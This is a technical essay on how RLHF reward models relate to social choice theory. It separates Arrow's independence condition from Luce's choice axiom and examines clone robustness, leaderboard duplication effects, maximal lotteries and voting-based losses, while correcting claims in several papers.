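The remaining approach drops the assumption that a person's liking for one response is independent of their liking for another. In a correlated probit model, each person's utilities for all the responses come from a joint normal distribution. The model can therefore represent a population in which people who like "cat" more than average also tend to like "feline" more than average.

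*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that pairwise data cannot determine the correlations between the utilities of three or more options, even with unlimited comparisons and a fixed convention for the scale of the utilities. In the simplest case, all the options have the same average utility, and each option in a pair wins half the time whatever the correlations are.

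Choices from three options again provide the missing information. Suppose "dog", "cat" and "feline" have the same average utility and equally variable utilities, and liking for "dog" is independent of liking for the other two:

| Correlation between "cat" and "feline" | Any pair | "Dog" chosen from all three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 38% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 45% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

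Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that choices from every set of three determine all the average utilities and correlations, apart from changes of scale that never affect a choice. Their proof excludes perfect correlation, so the last row is a limiting case. Fitting a better model therefore requires choices from the same menus that cause errors in a standard reward model.

The number of observations their estimation method needs grows roughly with the square of the number of options, and they prove that no method can do much better. But the guarantee also includes a factor of 1/γ²⁴, where γ is a lower bound on the probability of any ranking of any three options. Three options have six rankings, so γ is at most one-sixth and the factor is at least 4.7 × 10¹⁸. The theorem therefore shows how the data requirement grows, but not how many labels a developer would need in practice.

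In simulations with equal average utilities and strong correlations, the model trained on three-way choices correctly predicted a person's preference between two options 79% of the time, after seeing how that person ranked four others. The standard logit and the probit trained on pairs were both right about half the time.

The gains on real data were much smaller. On one set of sushi rankings, the three-way probit was right 68% of the time and the logit 66%. On jokes and most of the film ratings from Netflix and MovieLens, the two were about equally accurate. The probit trained on pairs usually did worse than the logit, which suggests that trying to learn correlations from pairs can be worse than ignoring them.

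Correlations made a clearer difference to the choice of a menu. The best two kinds of sushi to offer were tuna and fatty tuna under the logit, but tuna and sea urchin under the three-way probit. Sea urchin is divisive but appeals to people who are less keen on tuna.

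## What follows when a reward depends on the other responses compared?

A trained reward model takes a prompt and one response as input, so the response's score does not depend on how many candidates a developer has generated, and dropping a candidate never changes the order of the rest. However, the score that the model learns for a response during training depends on which other responses annotators compared it with.

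### How often each rival appears

The choice of rivals enters through the Borda score. Halpern and colleagues average it over rivals drawn from the distribution of responses that the developer samples for comparison. (A response drawn against itself counts as a tie.)

In the example, two people rank the colors red, green, blue and three rank them blue, red, green. If *g* is the share of sampled responses that are green, red's Borda score minus blue's is 0.5*g* − 0.1. Red therefore ranks first if green makes up more than a fifth of the sample, and blue ranks first if it makes up less, even though the three colors and everyone's preferences are the same in both cases.

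With chatbots, these frequencies usually come from the starting model, because it generates the responses. An answer counts for more as a rival if the model produces it often. If a developer collects more labels after tuning, the tuned model will supply a different mix of rivals, so the ranking can change even if the annotators' opinions stay the same.

When there are few options, evaluators can correct for how often each pair is compared. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes how LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, divides the weight of each vote by the probability of showing that pair of models, so that every pair counts equally. This doesn't help with individual chatbot responses, because each usually appears in only one comparison. It also doesn't determine which options should be included.

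### Near-copies can reverse the order of other responses

Clones are a particular problem because language models produce many of them. A sample can contain a dozen paraphrases of one answer, and the number of paraphrases has little to do with what people want.

Suppose eight people rank three responses *a c b*, seven rank them *b a c*, and five rank them *b c a*. The developer then adds *c′*, a paraphrase of *c* that everyone likes exactly as much as *c*.

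| | Without *c′* | With *c′* |
|---|---|---|
| Borda points for *a* | 23 | 38 |
| Borda points for *b* | 24 | 36 |
| Fitted score of *a* minus fitted score of *b* | −0.07 | 0.11 |

Response *b* is the favorite of 12 out of 20 people, but it loses the lead to *a* when a second copy of *c*, the least popular response, is added. The copy gives each response another comparison with *c*. This helps *a* more than *b*, because 15 people prefer *a* to *c* and only 12 prefer *b* to *c*.

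With pairwise comparisons, extra copies of a response help whichever other responses do best against it. This differs from the vote splitting that Xu and colleagues describe, where people choose from more than two responses at once and extra copies hurt the response they duplicate.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, state formally what it would take to avoid this. Let *r* be the rewards learned from a set of responses, and *r′* the rewards learned after adding a response *y′* to the set. A training method is robust to approximate clones if, for every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that whenever *y′* lies within ε of some response *y* already in the set,

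|*r′*(*y*) − *r′*(*y′*)| ≤ δ, and |*r′*(*z*) − *r*(*z*)| ≤ δ for every *z* in the original set.

The first inequality requires the two near-copies to get nearly the same reward, and the second requires every old reward to barely change. Standard Bradley–Terry training violates the second. In the example, the gap between *a* and *b* changes by 0.18 no matter how closely *c′* resembles *c*, so at least one of their scores must move by almost 0.09.

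### Weighting responses by how much space they cover

The remedy in Procaccia and colleagues gives less weight to responses in crowded regions. It represents every possible response as a point in space, as text embeddings do, so that similar responses are close together. The weight *w*(*y*) is the share of the space that is closer to *y* than to any other response in the sample. The weighted loss is

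−Σ *w*(*y*) *w*(*y′*) P(*y* ≻ *y′*) log σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y′*)) + (λ/2) Σ *w*(*y*) *r*(*y*)²,

where the first sum runs over all ordered pairs of different responses, and λ sets the size of a penalty on large scores.

If *a*, *b* and *c* each cover a third of the space, adding *c′* leaves *a* and *b* with about a third each. *c* and *c′* share the remaining third, so together they count as much as *c* did alone, and *b* regains its lead of 0.07. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted loss is robust to approximate clones as long as people's preferences change gradually with distance. They also trained neural networks on language models' judgments of answers to one prompt, with and without added clones. The clones changed the rewards learned with the standard loss much more than those learned with the weighted loss.

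The result depends on how the developer measures similarity. A polite refusal and a rude one are near-copies under some embeddings and far apart under others. Halpern and colleagues also note that the developer no longer has to find duplicates but has to decide when two responses count as close.

Neither clone robustness nor Arrow's IIA implies the other. The weighted loss is robust to clones but violates Arrow's IIA. When the responses cover equal shares of the space, it is the ordinary loss with equal weights, apart from the penalty, so a change of mind about green can still reverse the order of red and blue. The rule that copies Ann's ranking when there are three options and Bob's when there are four satisfies Arrow's IIA, but adding a clone as the fourth option can reverse the order of the other three.

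Arrow's IIA requires only that the order of two options stay the same, however people change their rankings of the others. Clone robustness applies only when a new response closely resembles an existing one, but it preserves every score, not just the order. It is therefore stronger than the traditional "independence of clones" in voting theory, which Procaccia and colleagues describe as requiring only that the winner stay the same.

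### Nominating extra models on a leaderboard

The example with *c′* also shows how someone could manipulate a ranking. To help model A overtake model B, they could enter copies of a third model that usually loses to A but beats B.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested how much duplicating one model can raise another's rank, using a public set of about 100,000 LMArena votes covering 55 models. For each target model, they looked for the model whose duplication would help the target most, added up to ten copies of that model and its votes, and refitted the Bradley–Terry scores. The largest gain was 15 places, from 19th to 4th, and most were between one and seven places. Models just below a cluster of close competitors were the easiest to move up, because a small increase in score takes them past several rivals.

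Something similar may happen without manipulation. Fleisig and colleagues compared rankings with and without each family of models, and found that including a family could move an unrelated model by one to four places. Removing the same number of random votes also moved models, but this accounts for only some of the effect.

The proposed defense borrows from a voting rule used in Nauru, which gives a candidate one point for a first place, half a point for a second, a third of a point for a third, and so on. It ranks the models by head-to-head results, gives the model in place *r* a weight of 1/*r*, and uses the weights to make wins by strong models count for more. This cut the largest possible gain from 15 places to eight, but the average possible gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. The weighting therefore reduces the largest jumps but not ordinary ones. Limiting how many similar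 models a company can submit at once seems a more direct solution.

Fleisig and colleagues calculated these figures by refitting old votes and did not try to manipulate the live site. They also assumed that each copy would get the same results as the original. The amount of manipulation needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes, and LMArena's main text leaderboard has more than five million.

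### When everyone agrees

Even when rewards depend on the other responses compared, Bradley–Terry training respects unanimous preferences, provided each response can have any score. If everyone prefers *a* to *b*, then anyone who prefers *b* to some third response must also prefer *a* to it. So *a* does at least as well as *b* against every other response and beats *b* itself, which gives *a* the higher Borda score and the higher reward. Economists call respecting unanimous preferences Pareto optimality.

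The guarantee can fail when one formula has to score every response. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies linear rewards, which are weighted sums of a response's features. Its counterexample has two groups of people who also score responses linearly. Suppose the first group, two-thirds of the population, adds a response's two features together, while the second group cares only about having less of the first feature.

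| Response | Features | First group's score | Second group's score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
| *b* | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0.47 |
| *c* | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *c′* | (−0.01, 0.02) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.005 |

The groups rank *a*, *b* and *c* in opposite orders, and the best fit spaces the three rewards evenly. The only linear formula that does this multiplies the first feature by 0.47 and ignores the second. Ge and colleagues then add a near-copy of each response, which hardly changes the fit. Everyone prefers the near-copy *c′* to *c*, but *c′* has slightly less of the first feature, so its reward is lower. Ge and colleagues prove that the same kind of failure occurs for a broad class of convex losses, including the logistic loss.

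Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain that unanimity fails because the loss limits how far the model can separate responses. When people disagree, a large gap between rewards increases the loss whichever response it favors. The model therefore prioritizes comparisons that are frequent or involve large differences in features. The comparison of *c* with *c′* involves a tiny difference, so getting it wrong adds almost nothing to the loss. Unanimity thus fails for much the same reason as Arrow's IIA, because how the model ranks one pair depends on the other comparisons in the data.

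Unanimity can still fail with a more flexible reward model. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given suitable limits on the size of their parameters. They conjecture that the same holds for deeper networks.

Linear rewards can be made to respect unanimous preferences by changing the comparisons instead of the model. Each comparison has a direction and a length in feature space, measured from one response to the other. If the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have the same length, the fitted reward respects every unanimous preference, including those about pairs that annotators never compared. The proof requires people's own scores to be linear and at least two people to differ. Unanimity can fail if the lengths vary, even when the directions are evenly spread.

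A developer can easily equalize the lengths by rescaling each difference before computing the loss, but covering the directions evenly might require more labels or heavy reweighting. After both changes, the reward can still contradict the majority, even when some linear reward would agree with the majority on every pair.

Thousands of annotators are unlikely to agree perfectly. Hollender and Kraiczy consider a more plausible case of agreement, in which the "voters" are a few written principles. If one response is more helpful, more honest and less harmful than another, it would be odd for the reward model to score it lower.

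### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing the single score with a maximal lottery. A lottery here is a set of probabilities for producing each response. To compare two lotteries, draw a response from each and ask a random person which they prefer. A lottery is maximal if no other lottery beats it on average. In symbols, let *M*(*a*, *b*) = P(*a* ≻ *b*) − P(*b* ≻ *a*) be the margin by which people prefer *a* to *b*. The lottery *p* is maximal if

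Σ *p*(*a*) *M*(*a*, *b*) *q*(*b*) ≥ 0 for every lottery *q*,

with the sum running over all pairs of options. This makes *p* an optimal strategy in a two-player game where each player picks a response and the more popular one wins. The minimax theorem of game theory guarantees that such a strategy exists.

A maximal lottery gives all the probability to an option that beats every other by majority. If three options form a majority cycle, each one's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, give an example in which 100 delegates consider four budget proposals. Proposal A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10, and C beats A by 10. The maximal lottery gives A and B a probability of one-sixth each, C two-thirds, and the fourth proposal, D, zero.

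Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model toward such a lottery. The developer uses a model that predicts which of two responses people prefer, and looks for the policy π that does best against its strongest opponent:

max over π, min over π′, of P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a person prefers π's response to π′'s. In practice the policy trains against versions of itself, usually with the familiar penalty for drifting from the starting model. Without the penalty, and with a finite set of responses, the solution is exactly the maximal lottery.

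One argument for this approach does not involve IIA. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Gölz and colleagues about how much average satisfaction a method can lose in the worst case. Suppose each person's true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let η measure how sharply their choices respond to a difference in reward. For large η, a policy tuned to a Bradley–Terry reward without a drift penalty can have an average reward lower than the best possible by a factor of about η or more. For maximal lotteries the factor is at most about η/2, and no other method that uses one anonymous comparison per person can guarantee a smaller one.

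### Independence for lotteries

Brandl and Brandt adapt Arrow's IIA by treating lotteries as the options. They assume that a person prefers one lottery to another if it is more likely to return the option that the person ranks higher. Their condition requires that if every person's preferences among lotteries over any subset of the original options are the same in two profiles, the group's preferences among those lotteries are the same too.

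Comparing lotteries by their average margin meets this condition, because only the margins within the subset affect the result. Brandl and Brandt prove that, given some technical assumptions, this is the only rule that also treats all people alike and respects unanimity. The rule avoids the dictator in Arrow's theorem because it doesn't require the group's preferences to form a ranking. They can cycle, as they do among A, B and C, and some lottery will still be unbeaten by any other.

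Unlike a Bradley–Terry model, Nash learning uses a separate preference probability for each pair of responses, so the group's preference between *a* and *b* depends only on how people rank those two.

In the finished lottery, however, the odds between two options can depend on how people rank a third. In the three-person profile *a b c*, *b c a*, *c a b*, the majorities form a cycle with equal margins, and the maximal lottery gives each option a probability of one third. If the second person changes their ranking to *b a c*, then *a* beats both of the others and gets all the probability. Now *a* is certain to be chosen, where before it was only as likely as *b*, although nobody has changed how they rank *a* against *b*.

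### A cycle breaks Luce's axiom

The same cycle shows that maximal lotteries violate Luce's choice axiom. From a menu of *a* and *b*, the rule always chooses *a*, which wins by two votes to one. From all three options, it chooses *b* a third of the time. Luce's axiom requires the probability of *b* on the full menu to be

*p*(*b*, {*a*, *b*}) · *p*({*a*, *b*}, {*a*, *b*, *c*}) = 0 × ⅔ = 0.

Maximal lotteries violate even the general form of Luce's choice axiom, which allows probabilities of zero. Adding *c* also raises the probability of *b*, which violates regularity, so Peleg and Pattanaik's theorem about random dictatorship does not apply to them.

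Contraction consistency does hold when applied to lotteries. When someone withdraws proposal D from the budget example, the best mixture of A, B and C is still available, and the rule still chooses it. But removing *c* from the three-person cycle also removes the lottery that gave each option a one-third chance, so the condition does not restrict what the rule chooses instead.

### The color experiments

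Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested both approaches on the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 language model. They trained one policy with ordinary RLHF and the other with self-play preference optimization, a form of Nash learning. The prompt asked for a favorite color, and each training set had 2,048 comparisons drawn from a simulated population.

| Simulated population | Ordinary RLHF | Nash learning |
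|---|---|---|
| Red and blue only, three of five people prefer blue | Nearly always blue | Nearly always blue |
| The same five people, with green added | Nearly always red | Nearly always blue |
| Three people in a majority cycle | Always green | About a third each |

They conclude from the first two rows that maximal lottery methods satisfy IIA. But blue beats every other color in both of those populations, so a method that follows majorities would choose it both times. The result is different in their cyclic population, where Ana ranks the colors red, blue, green, Bob ranks them green, red, blue, and Carla ranks them blue, green, red. With only red and blue available, red wins by two votes to one, and the maximal lottery always chooses it. Adding green lowers red's probability to a third and raises blue's from zero to a third. The finished lottery is stable when a new option loses to the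 existing winner, but not in general.

The experiments are also easier than real training. They had only three possible answers, and the Nash learner used the exact share of simulated voters who preferred each color. With real text, a model would have to estimate those shares for pairs of responses that nobody has compared.

Near-copies are less of a problem for maximal lotteries than for Bradley–Terry training. An exact copy does not affect the probabilities of the other responses, but according to Halpern and colleagues, an approximate copy can change the lottery no matter how close it is. For example, suppose people are evenly split between *a* and *b*, so any mixture of the two is maximal. If *a′* is *a* with one typo corrected, and the correction wins over one person who preferred *b*, then *a′* beats both *a* and *b* and gets all the probability.

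A more serious drawback is that if just 51% of people prefer *a* to every other response, the maximal lottery always produces *a*. Its result also doesn't depend on how concentrated the opposition is. Haghtalab and colleagues describe two populations with identical pairwise results for six models. In one, 60% of people rank the models from *a* to *f* and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. In the other, everyone's favorite is *a*, *b* or *c*. A leaderboard showing the top three models would include everyone's favorite in the second population, but would show 40% of the first only the three models they like least. Any method that uses only pairwise shares, including Bradley–Terry and Nash learning, gives the same result for both populations.

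### Losses that imitate voting rules

Another proposal keeps the single score but changes the loss. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) design losses to imitate the Copeland and Kemeny rules, which follow majorities more closely than the Borda count does. The Copeland rule counts majority wins, and the Kemeny rule chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual judgments about pairs.

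Let Δ be the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. The soft Kemeny loss for a label is

σ(−Δ/τ),

where τ is a small positive number. The loss is close to 0 when the model agrees with the label and close to 1 when it disagrees, so the total is roughly a count of disagreements. Under the logistic loss, by contrast, a label costs more the further the model is from agreeing with it.

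The soft Copeland loss is

−tanh[*k*(σ(Δ/τ) − ½)] + (λ/2)Δ²,

where *k* sets how quickly the first term levels off and λ limits the size of the gaps. An and colleagues argue that this leads to the Copeland rule, but their proof does not establish it. They show that, for a fixed reward model, a smoothed score approaches a count of the rivals that the model itself ranks lower. That leaves open whether the model's ranking matches the majority contests among people. In fact, when *k* is large and λ is small, each label costs about −1 if the model agrees and +1 if it disagrees. Minimizing the total then minimizes disagreements, which is the Kemeny rule again.

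In their simulations, with five to nine options, the soft Copeland loss reliably found the Copeland winner when the majorities were stable. This does not settle the matter, because the two rules agree whenever one option beats all the others.

Like the Copeland rule, the Kemeny rule violates Arrow's IIA. Suppose that among 20 people, 12 prefer *a* to *b*, 14 prefer *b* to *c*, and 13 prefer *c* to *a*. No ranking can agree with all three majorities, so the rule overrules the narrowest one and ranks them *b c a*. If two people then switch to preferring *a* to *c*, the majority for *c* over *a* shrinks to 11 and becomes the narrowest. The ranking is now *a b c*, so *a* has moved above *b* even though nobody changed their preference between the two.

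These losses still produce scores, so Arrow's theorem applies to them too. Changing the loss can change which violations of independence occur, and a loss that follows majorities more closely may well be worth using. But no loss removes every violation without giving up unanimity or creating a dictator.

### Methods compared

The table applies when developers use Luce's formula to turn scores into choice probabilities. Responses can have any score unless otherwise noted. The entries for Arrow's IIA cover the choice between two options when people change their minds about the rest.

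| Method | Arrow's IIA | Luce's choice axiom | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry training | Violates | Satisfies | Satisfies |
| Bradley–Terry training with linear rewards | Violates | Satisfies | Can violate |
| Bradley–Terry training with clone weights | Violates | Satisfies | Satisfies |
| Bradley–Terry training on majority labels (Copeland) | Violates | Satisfies | Satisfies |
| Losses that imitate Copeland or Kemeny | Violates | Satisfies | Satisfies |
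| A separate Bradley–Terry model for each annotator, with scores averaged | Satisfies a probabilistic version if no annotator is ever certain | Satisfies | Satisfies |
| Random dictatorship | Satisfies | Violates | Satisfies |
| Maximal lotteries and unpenalized Nash learning | Satisfies for a menu of two, but the odds on longer menus can change | Violates | Satisfies |

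## Which claims about reward models rest on the confusion?

Someone who reads RLHF papers without distinguishing Arrow's IIA from Luce's choice axiom can easily draw false conclusions from true statements. Most of the premises in the five arguments below appear in print, but the inferences are ones a reader might draw and do not come from the papers.

### "Bradley–Terry satisfies IIA, so the reward model must have a dictator or violate unanimity"

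The premise is true if "IIA" means Luce's axiom, which the fitted choice probabilities satisfy. But Arrow's theorem assumes Arrow's IIA, a condition on the procedure that turns people's preferences into scores. So the argument is invalid, and its conclusion is false whenever each response can have any score.

Arrow's theorem implies that Bradley–Terry training with unrestricted scores must violate Arrow's IIA when there are three or more responses, because it returns a ranking for every profile, respects unanimity and has no dictator.

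Linear rewards can contradict a unanimous preference, but this does not rescue the argument, because Ge and colleagues derive the failure from the restriction to linear scores, not from any independence condition. Linear training also violates Arrow's IIA. Both failures are consistent with Arrow's theorem, which requires only that at least one of its conditions fail.

### "People's choices violate IIA, so Arrow's theorem does not apply to human feedback"

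This premise is also about Luce's axiom. Xu and colleagues say that people's preferences between texts violate it, and votes on Chatbot Arena violate the product rule. But Arrow's theorem assumes that each person has a ranking, not that people satisfy Luce's axiom. Its independence condition restricts the rule that combines the rankings.

A population can violate Luce's axiom just because its members disagree. In the example with "dog", "cat" and "feline", every person has an ordinary, stable ranking, and Arrow's theorem is about populations of such people.

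The argument would have some force if individuals changed their rankings from menu to menu. Morgenbesser prefers apple to blueberry only when there is no cherry, so a profile cannot list a single ranking for him. There is little evidence that people judge text this way. Bakshi and colleagues used language models as judges, and when they held the prompt fixed, the average shift was too small to distinguish from zero.

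*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* gives other reasons for caution and calls results like Arrow's "suggestive but not directly dispositive" for RLHF. Drawing on Dai and Fleisig, it says a chatbot's possible responses form a vast, structured space instead of a short list of candidates, and that the model changes as developers collect data. The second point is a real difference from Arrow's framework, where the options stay fixed.

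The size of the response space matters less, because Arrow's theorem applies to any three responses that people could rank in any order, however many others exist. Under a rule that satisfies Arrow's IIA, the ranking of those three depends only on how people rank them.

### "Relaxing Bradley–Terry's IIA escapes Arrow's theorem"

Arrow's theorem still applies if a developer replaces Bradley–Terry with a model that violates Luce's axiom but fits one score per response to everyone's comparisons, because those scores still produce a ranking.

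Thurstone's model with normal noise, for instance, violates Luce's axiom on menus of three or more. We can fit it to the two profiles of colors in which people change their minds about green but not about red against blue:

| Share who prefer red to blue | Profile 1 | Profile 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 40% | 40% |
| Predicted by Bradley–Terry | 57.6% | 36.7% |
| Predicted with normal noise | 58.6% | 36.8% |

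Both models reverse the order of red and blue, so the change of noise has done nothing to prevent the violation of Arrow's IIA.

Bakshi and colleagues mention two ways of relaxing the standard model. One is to vary the "temperature" between batches of training data. The temperature sets how strongly a difference in scores affects the predicted choice. Each answer still has a single score, so Arrow's theorem still applies. The other is to use a preference model without such scores, as in Nash learning. This avoids Arrow's dictator by giving up the group ranking.

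Relaxing Arrow's own condition, however, can avoid his theorem. The Borda count, for example, satisfies Maskin's weaker version. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs rules for three-party elections that also satisfy it, along with other sensible criteria, but are far from the Borda count. Gendler also identifies cases where only the Borda count meets the criteria. Whether a proposal to "relax IIA" can avoid Arrow's theorem therefore depends on which condition it relaxes.

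### "A reward model scores each response alone, so it satisfies Arrow's IIA"

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists as a limitation of Bradley–Terry that a response gets the same reward "regardless of what alternatives were available". This is true of a finished reward model, and it is why the model's predictions satisfy Luce's axiom. But Arrow's IIA compares what happens under two sets of preferences. If people's preferences change, the developer has to retrain the model, and the scores may change too.

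The *Guide* doesn't claim that reward models satisfy Arrow's IIA. But its statement would be false if "available" meant available to the annotators, because a response's score depends on which other responses they compared it with.

The argument works better if annotators grade each response separately and the developer averages the grades. The order of *a* and *b* then depends only on the grades for *a* and *b*. But this isn't quite Arrow's IIA, which concerns rankings. Suppose Ann gives *a* and *b* grades of 9 and 5, while Bob gives them 4 and 6, so *a* has the higher total, 13 to 11. If Bob lowers his grade for *a* to 1, *b* has the higher total, 11 to 10, although both people still rank the two responses as before. And annotators who see several responses on one screen may well adjust their grades in light of the others, in which case a third response can affect the order of *a* and *b*.

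### "A reward cannot represent a majority cycle, and this is Arrow's theorem"

The first half is true. It follows from scores being numbers, and it requires only one profile and no independence condition. Dong and colleagues give it as the reason some researchers have proposed alternatives to Bradley–Terry, and they don't attribute it to Arrow.

Arrow's theorem starts from the same difficulty and shows that no rule can return a ranking for every profile without violating one of Arrow's other conditions.

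Majority cycles and violations of Arrow's IIA can each occur without the other. Blue beats both other colors in each of the two color profiles, so neither profile has a majority cycle, yet Bradley–Terry training violates Arrow's IIA between them. Conversely, a rule that copies Ann's ranking satisfies Arrow's IIA, but it must contradict at least one majority whenever there is a cycle.

### A remark about Arrow in a paper on cycles

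*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) discusses both Arrow's condition and Luce's axiom. It proves that, if no pair is tied, some reward model agrees with every majority if and only if there is no majority cycle. Without a cycle, the majorities form a ranking, and any set of scores in that order agrees with every majority.

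A remark after the theorem contrasts the paper's result with earlier work on Arrow's theorem, which it describes as having established the "non-existence of a reward model". The remark is right to separate the two results, but its description of Arrow's theorem is loose. A reward model corresponds to the output of an aggregation rule at one profile. Arrow's theorem does not rule out such an output, and Bradley–Terry training produces one for every profile.

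The remark also leaves out a condition. A rule that always reverses Ann's ranking satisfies Arrow's IIA, has no dictator, and leaves open which of two options the group will prefer, although according to the remark no rule can do all three. To exclude this rule, the theorem needs the unanimity condition or a ban on reversed dictators.

A more important issue is whose preferences the main result describes. Liu and colleagues assume that each labeler's ranking is a random draw from a "Luce model". They warn readers not to confuse this with the Plackett–Luce model, but the formula for rankings is the same. They prove that, with at least three labelers and limits on how unequal the responses can be, a majority cycle becomes nearly certain as the number of responses grows. They conclude from this that reward-based methods cannot fully align a model with human preferences.

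A population that follows Plackett–Luce fits Bradley–Terry exactly and has no majority cycles, but a small sample of labelers from it can still have them. Suppose three labelers rank three responses whose chances of being someone's favorite are 60%, 30% and 10%. Their majorities form a cycle about 1.5% of the time, but with 300 separate sets of three such responses, the chance of at least one cycle is about 99%.

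So the impossibility applies to the exact majorities of a small panel. In the population the panel was drawn from, the true Bradley–Terry scores agree with every majority. A developer would usually care more about the population and want to treat the panel's accidental cycles as noise.

Populations that don't follow Plackett–Luce can have cycles. Liu and colleagues estimate by simulation that about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings of three responses produce a cycle.

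### Are the versions equivalent?

It is roughly true that the versions of IIA that vary the menu for a single chooser who always picks exactly one option are equivalent under mild conditions, and Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues extend the connection to random choices. But the equivalence is sometimes claimed for versions of IIA in general.

The claim that Luce's axiom and Arrow's IIA are equivalent is false. Bradley–Terry training satisfies Luce's axiom but violates Arrow's IIA, and random dictatorship does the reverse. No mild condition could make them equivalent, because a rule that gives every option some chance of being chosen can satisfy both Luce's axiom and the odds version of Arrow's IIA only by ignoring everyone's preferences.

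Economists have also complained that the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives" is used loosely. *Agenda manipulation-proofness, stalemates, and redundant elicitation in preference aggregation* (2022) says that writers have "stretched" it to cover changes in the available options while people's preferences stay fixed. The paper traces this usage to a misleading example of Arrow's.

Sana and colleagues make a more defensible claim of equivalence. They define IIA by comparing two profiles, then say that it is equivalent to requiring that removing a candidate never change the order of the rest. The claim is correct if the two profiles may have different candidates, which makes the definition what Holliday and Pacuit call variable-candidate IIA. If the candidates are fixed, the removal requirement is stronger than the definition.

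### Xu and colleagues, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues

Xu and colleagues credit Arrow's 1951 book with formalizing IIA, but the formula they use is Luce's axiom. They should have cited Luce's 1959 book, which is also in their bibliography. A reader who follows the reference to Arrow will find a condition on how societies combine preferences. The mistake doesn't affect their proofs, and it is understandable because Luce presented his axiom as a version of Arrow's principle.

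Maura-Rivero and colleagues do not confuse the two conditions. In an appendix, they explain that their claim about RLHF only appears to contradict Xu and colleagues, because different fields use "IIA" for different properties, and they refer readers to Ray's 1973 article. Their paper has some smaller problems:

- Their color example tests variable-candidate IIA instead of the version they define, although their conclusion about RLHF is correct for both.
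- Taken literally, the definition is too strong. It says that changes involving other options cannot change whether the rule selects *a* or *b*. A rule that selects *a* would then have to keep selecting it even if everyone moved *c* to first place. The appendix has a version for rankings that avoids this.
- They call independence of clones a special case of IIA. Variable-candidate IIA does protect the order of the existing options when someone adds a clone, but their formal definition keeps the options fixed, so it says nothing about adding one.

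The appendix also introduces Luce's axiom with an equation that contradicts it. The equation requires the odds of "dog" over "cat" on the short menu to equal the odds of "dog" over "cat" and "feline" combined on the longer one. We should expect this equality if "feline" is a clone of "cat", and that is a reason to reject Luce's axiom.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues then state the axiom correctly, and add that "this property" is connected to composition consistency, which maximal lotteries satisfy. Composition consistency requires a rule to treat a group of clones as a unit, so the connection makes sense if "this property" means the equation about clones. It would be misleading if the phrase meant Luce's axiom, which maximal lotteries violate.

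### Mishra on democratic alignment

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies Arrow's theorem to RLHF without making any of the five mistaken arguments. It correctly states Arrow's IIA as a condition on how a rule's output depends on people's preferences, and it never relies on Bradley–Terry.

Mishra's conclusion that there is "no unique voting rule" for democratic alignment doesn't follow from Arrow's theorem. Under the theorem, no rule satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, but this doesn't determine how many reasonable rules remain if we drop a condition. Without Arrow's IIA, developers can choose among the Borda, Copeland and Kemeny rules, which all treat people equally, but they need other arguments to make that choice. Mishra's proposal that developers disclose their voting rule is useful because different rules can give different results from the same preferences.

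The paper's example of such a difference is wrong. It has three groups of people who rank three outputs:

| Share of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 30% | *a b c* |
| 45% | *b c a* |
| 25% | *c a b* |

Mishra says that plurality voting selects *a* and majority rule selects *b*. But plurality voting selects *b*, which has the most first places, and the pairwise majorities form a cycle. Eliminating *c* and transferring its votes would make *a* the winner.

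Mishra also uses Sen's theorem on individual rights, which shows that no rule can always respect unanimous preferences while letting at least two people each decide a private matter. As Mishra notes, this theorem does not use IIA, so the dispute over the name does not affect it.

### An axiom table with a merged column

An and colleagues summarize the properties of several training losses in a table, which correctly lists Bradley–Terry training as violating Arrow's IIA. But the table puts IIA and local independence of irrelevant alternatives (LIIA) in one column, and the caption lists the Copeland and Kemeny rules as violating "IIA/LIIA".

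Local independence, in the usual definition by the economist Peyton Young, requires options that are next to each other in the group's ranking to stay in the same order when we remove all the other options and apply the rule again. *Agenda manipulation-proofness* points out that this condition applies within one profile, while Arrow's IIA compares profiles. Bradley–Terry training violates local independence too, because removing green from the five-person example reverses red and blue.

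The Kemeny rule, however, satisfies local independence, apart from ties. It picks the ranking with the fewest disagreements. If reordering a block of neighboring options reduced the disagreements within the block, it would also reduce the total, because the options in the block would keep their order relative to all the others. The block must therefore already be in its best order. This argument can fail if the model can produce only some rankings, as with linear rewards, but the caption's claim is about the Kemeny rule in general.

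The table's other columns also need care. It describes its setting as "(linear)" RLHF but marks Bradley–Terry as respecting unanimity, which Ge and colleagues disprove for linear rewards. It also marks the Kemeny losses as always choosing an option that beats every other head to head, but not always choosing one that a majority ranks first. This is impossible, because an option that a majority ranks first beats every other head to head. The likely cause is another ambiguous abbreviation, "PMC", which An and colleagues use for choosing an option that beats all others and Ge and colleagues use for returning the whole majority ranking when there is one.

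### A test for any sentence about "IIA"

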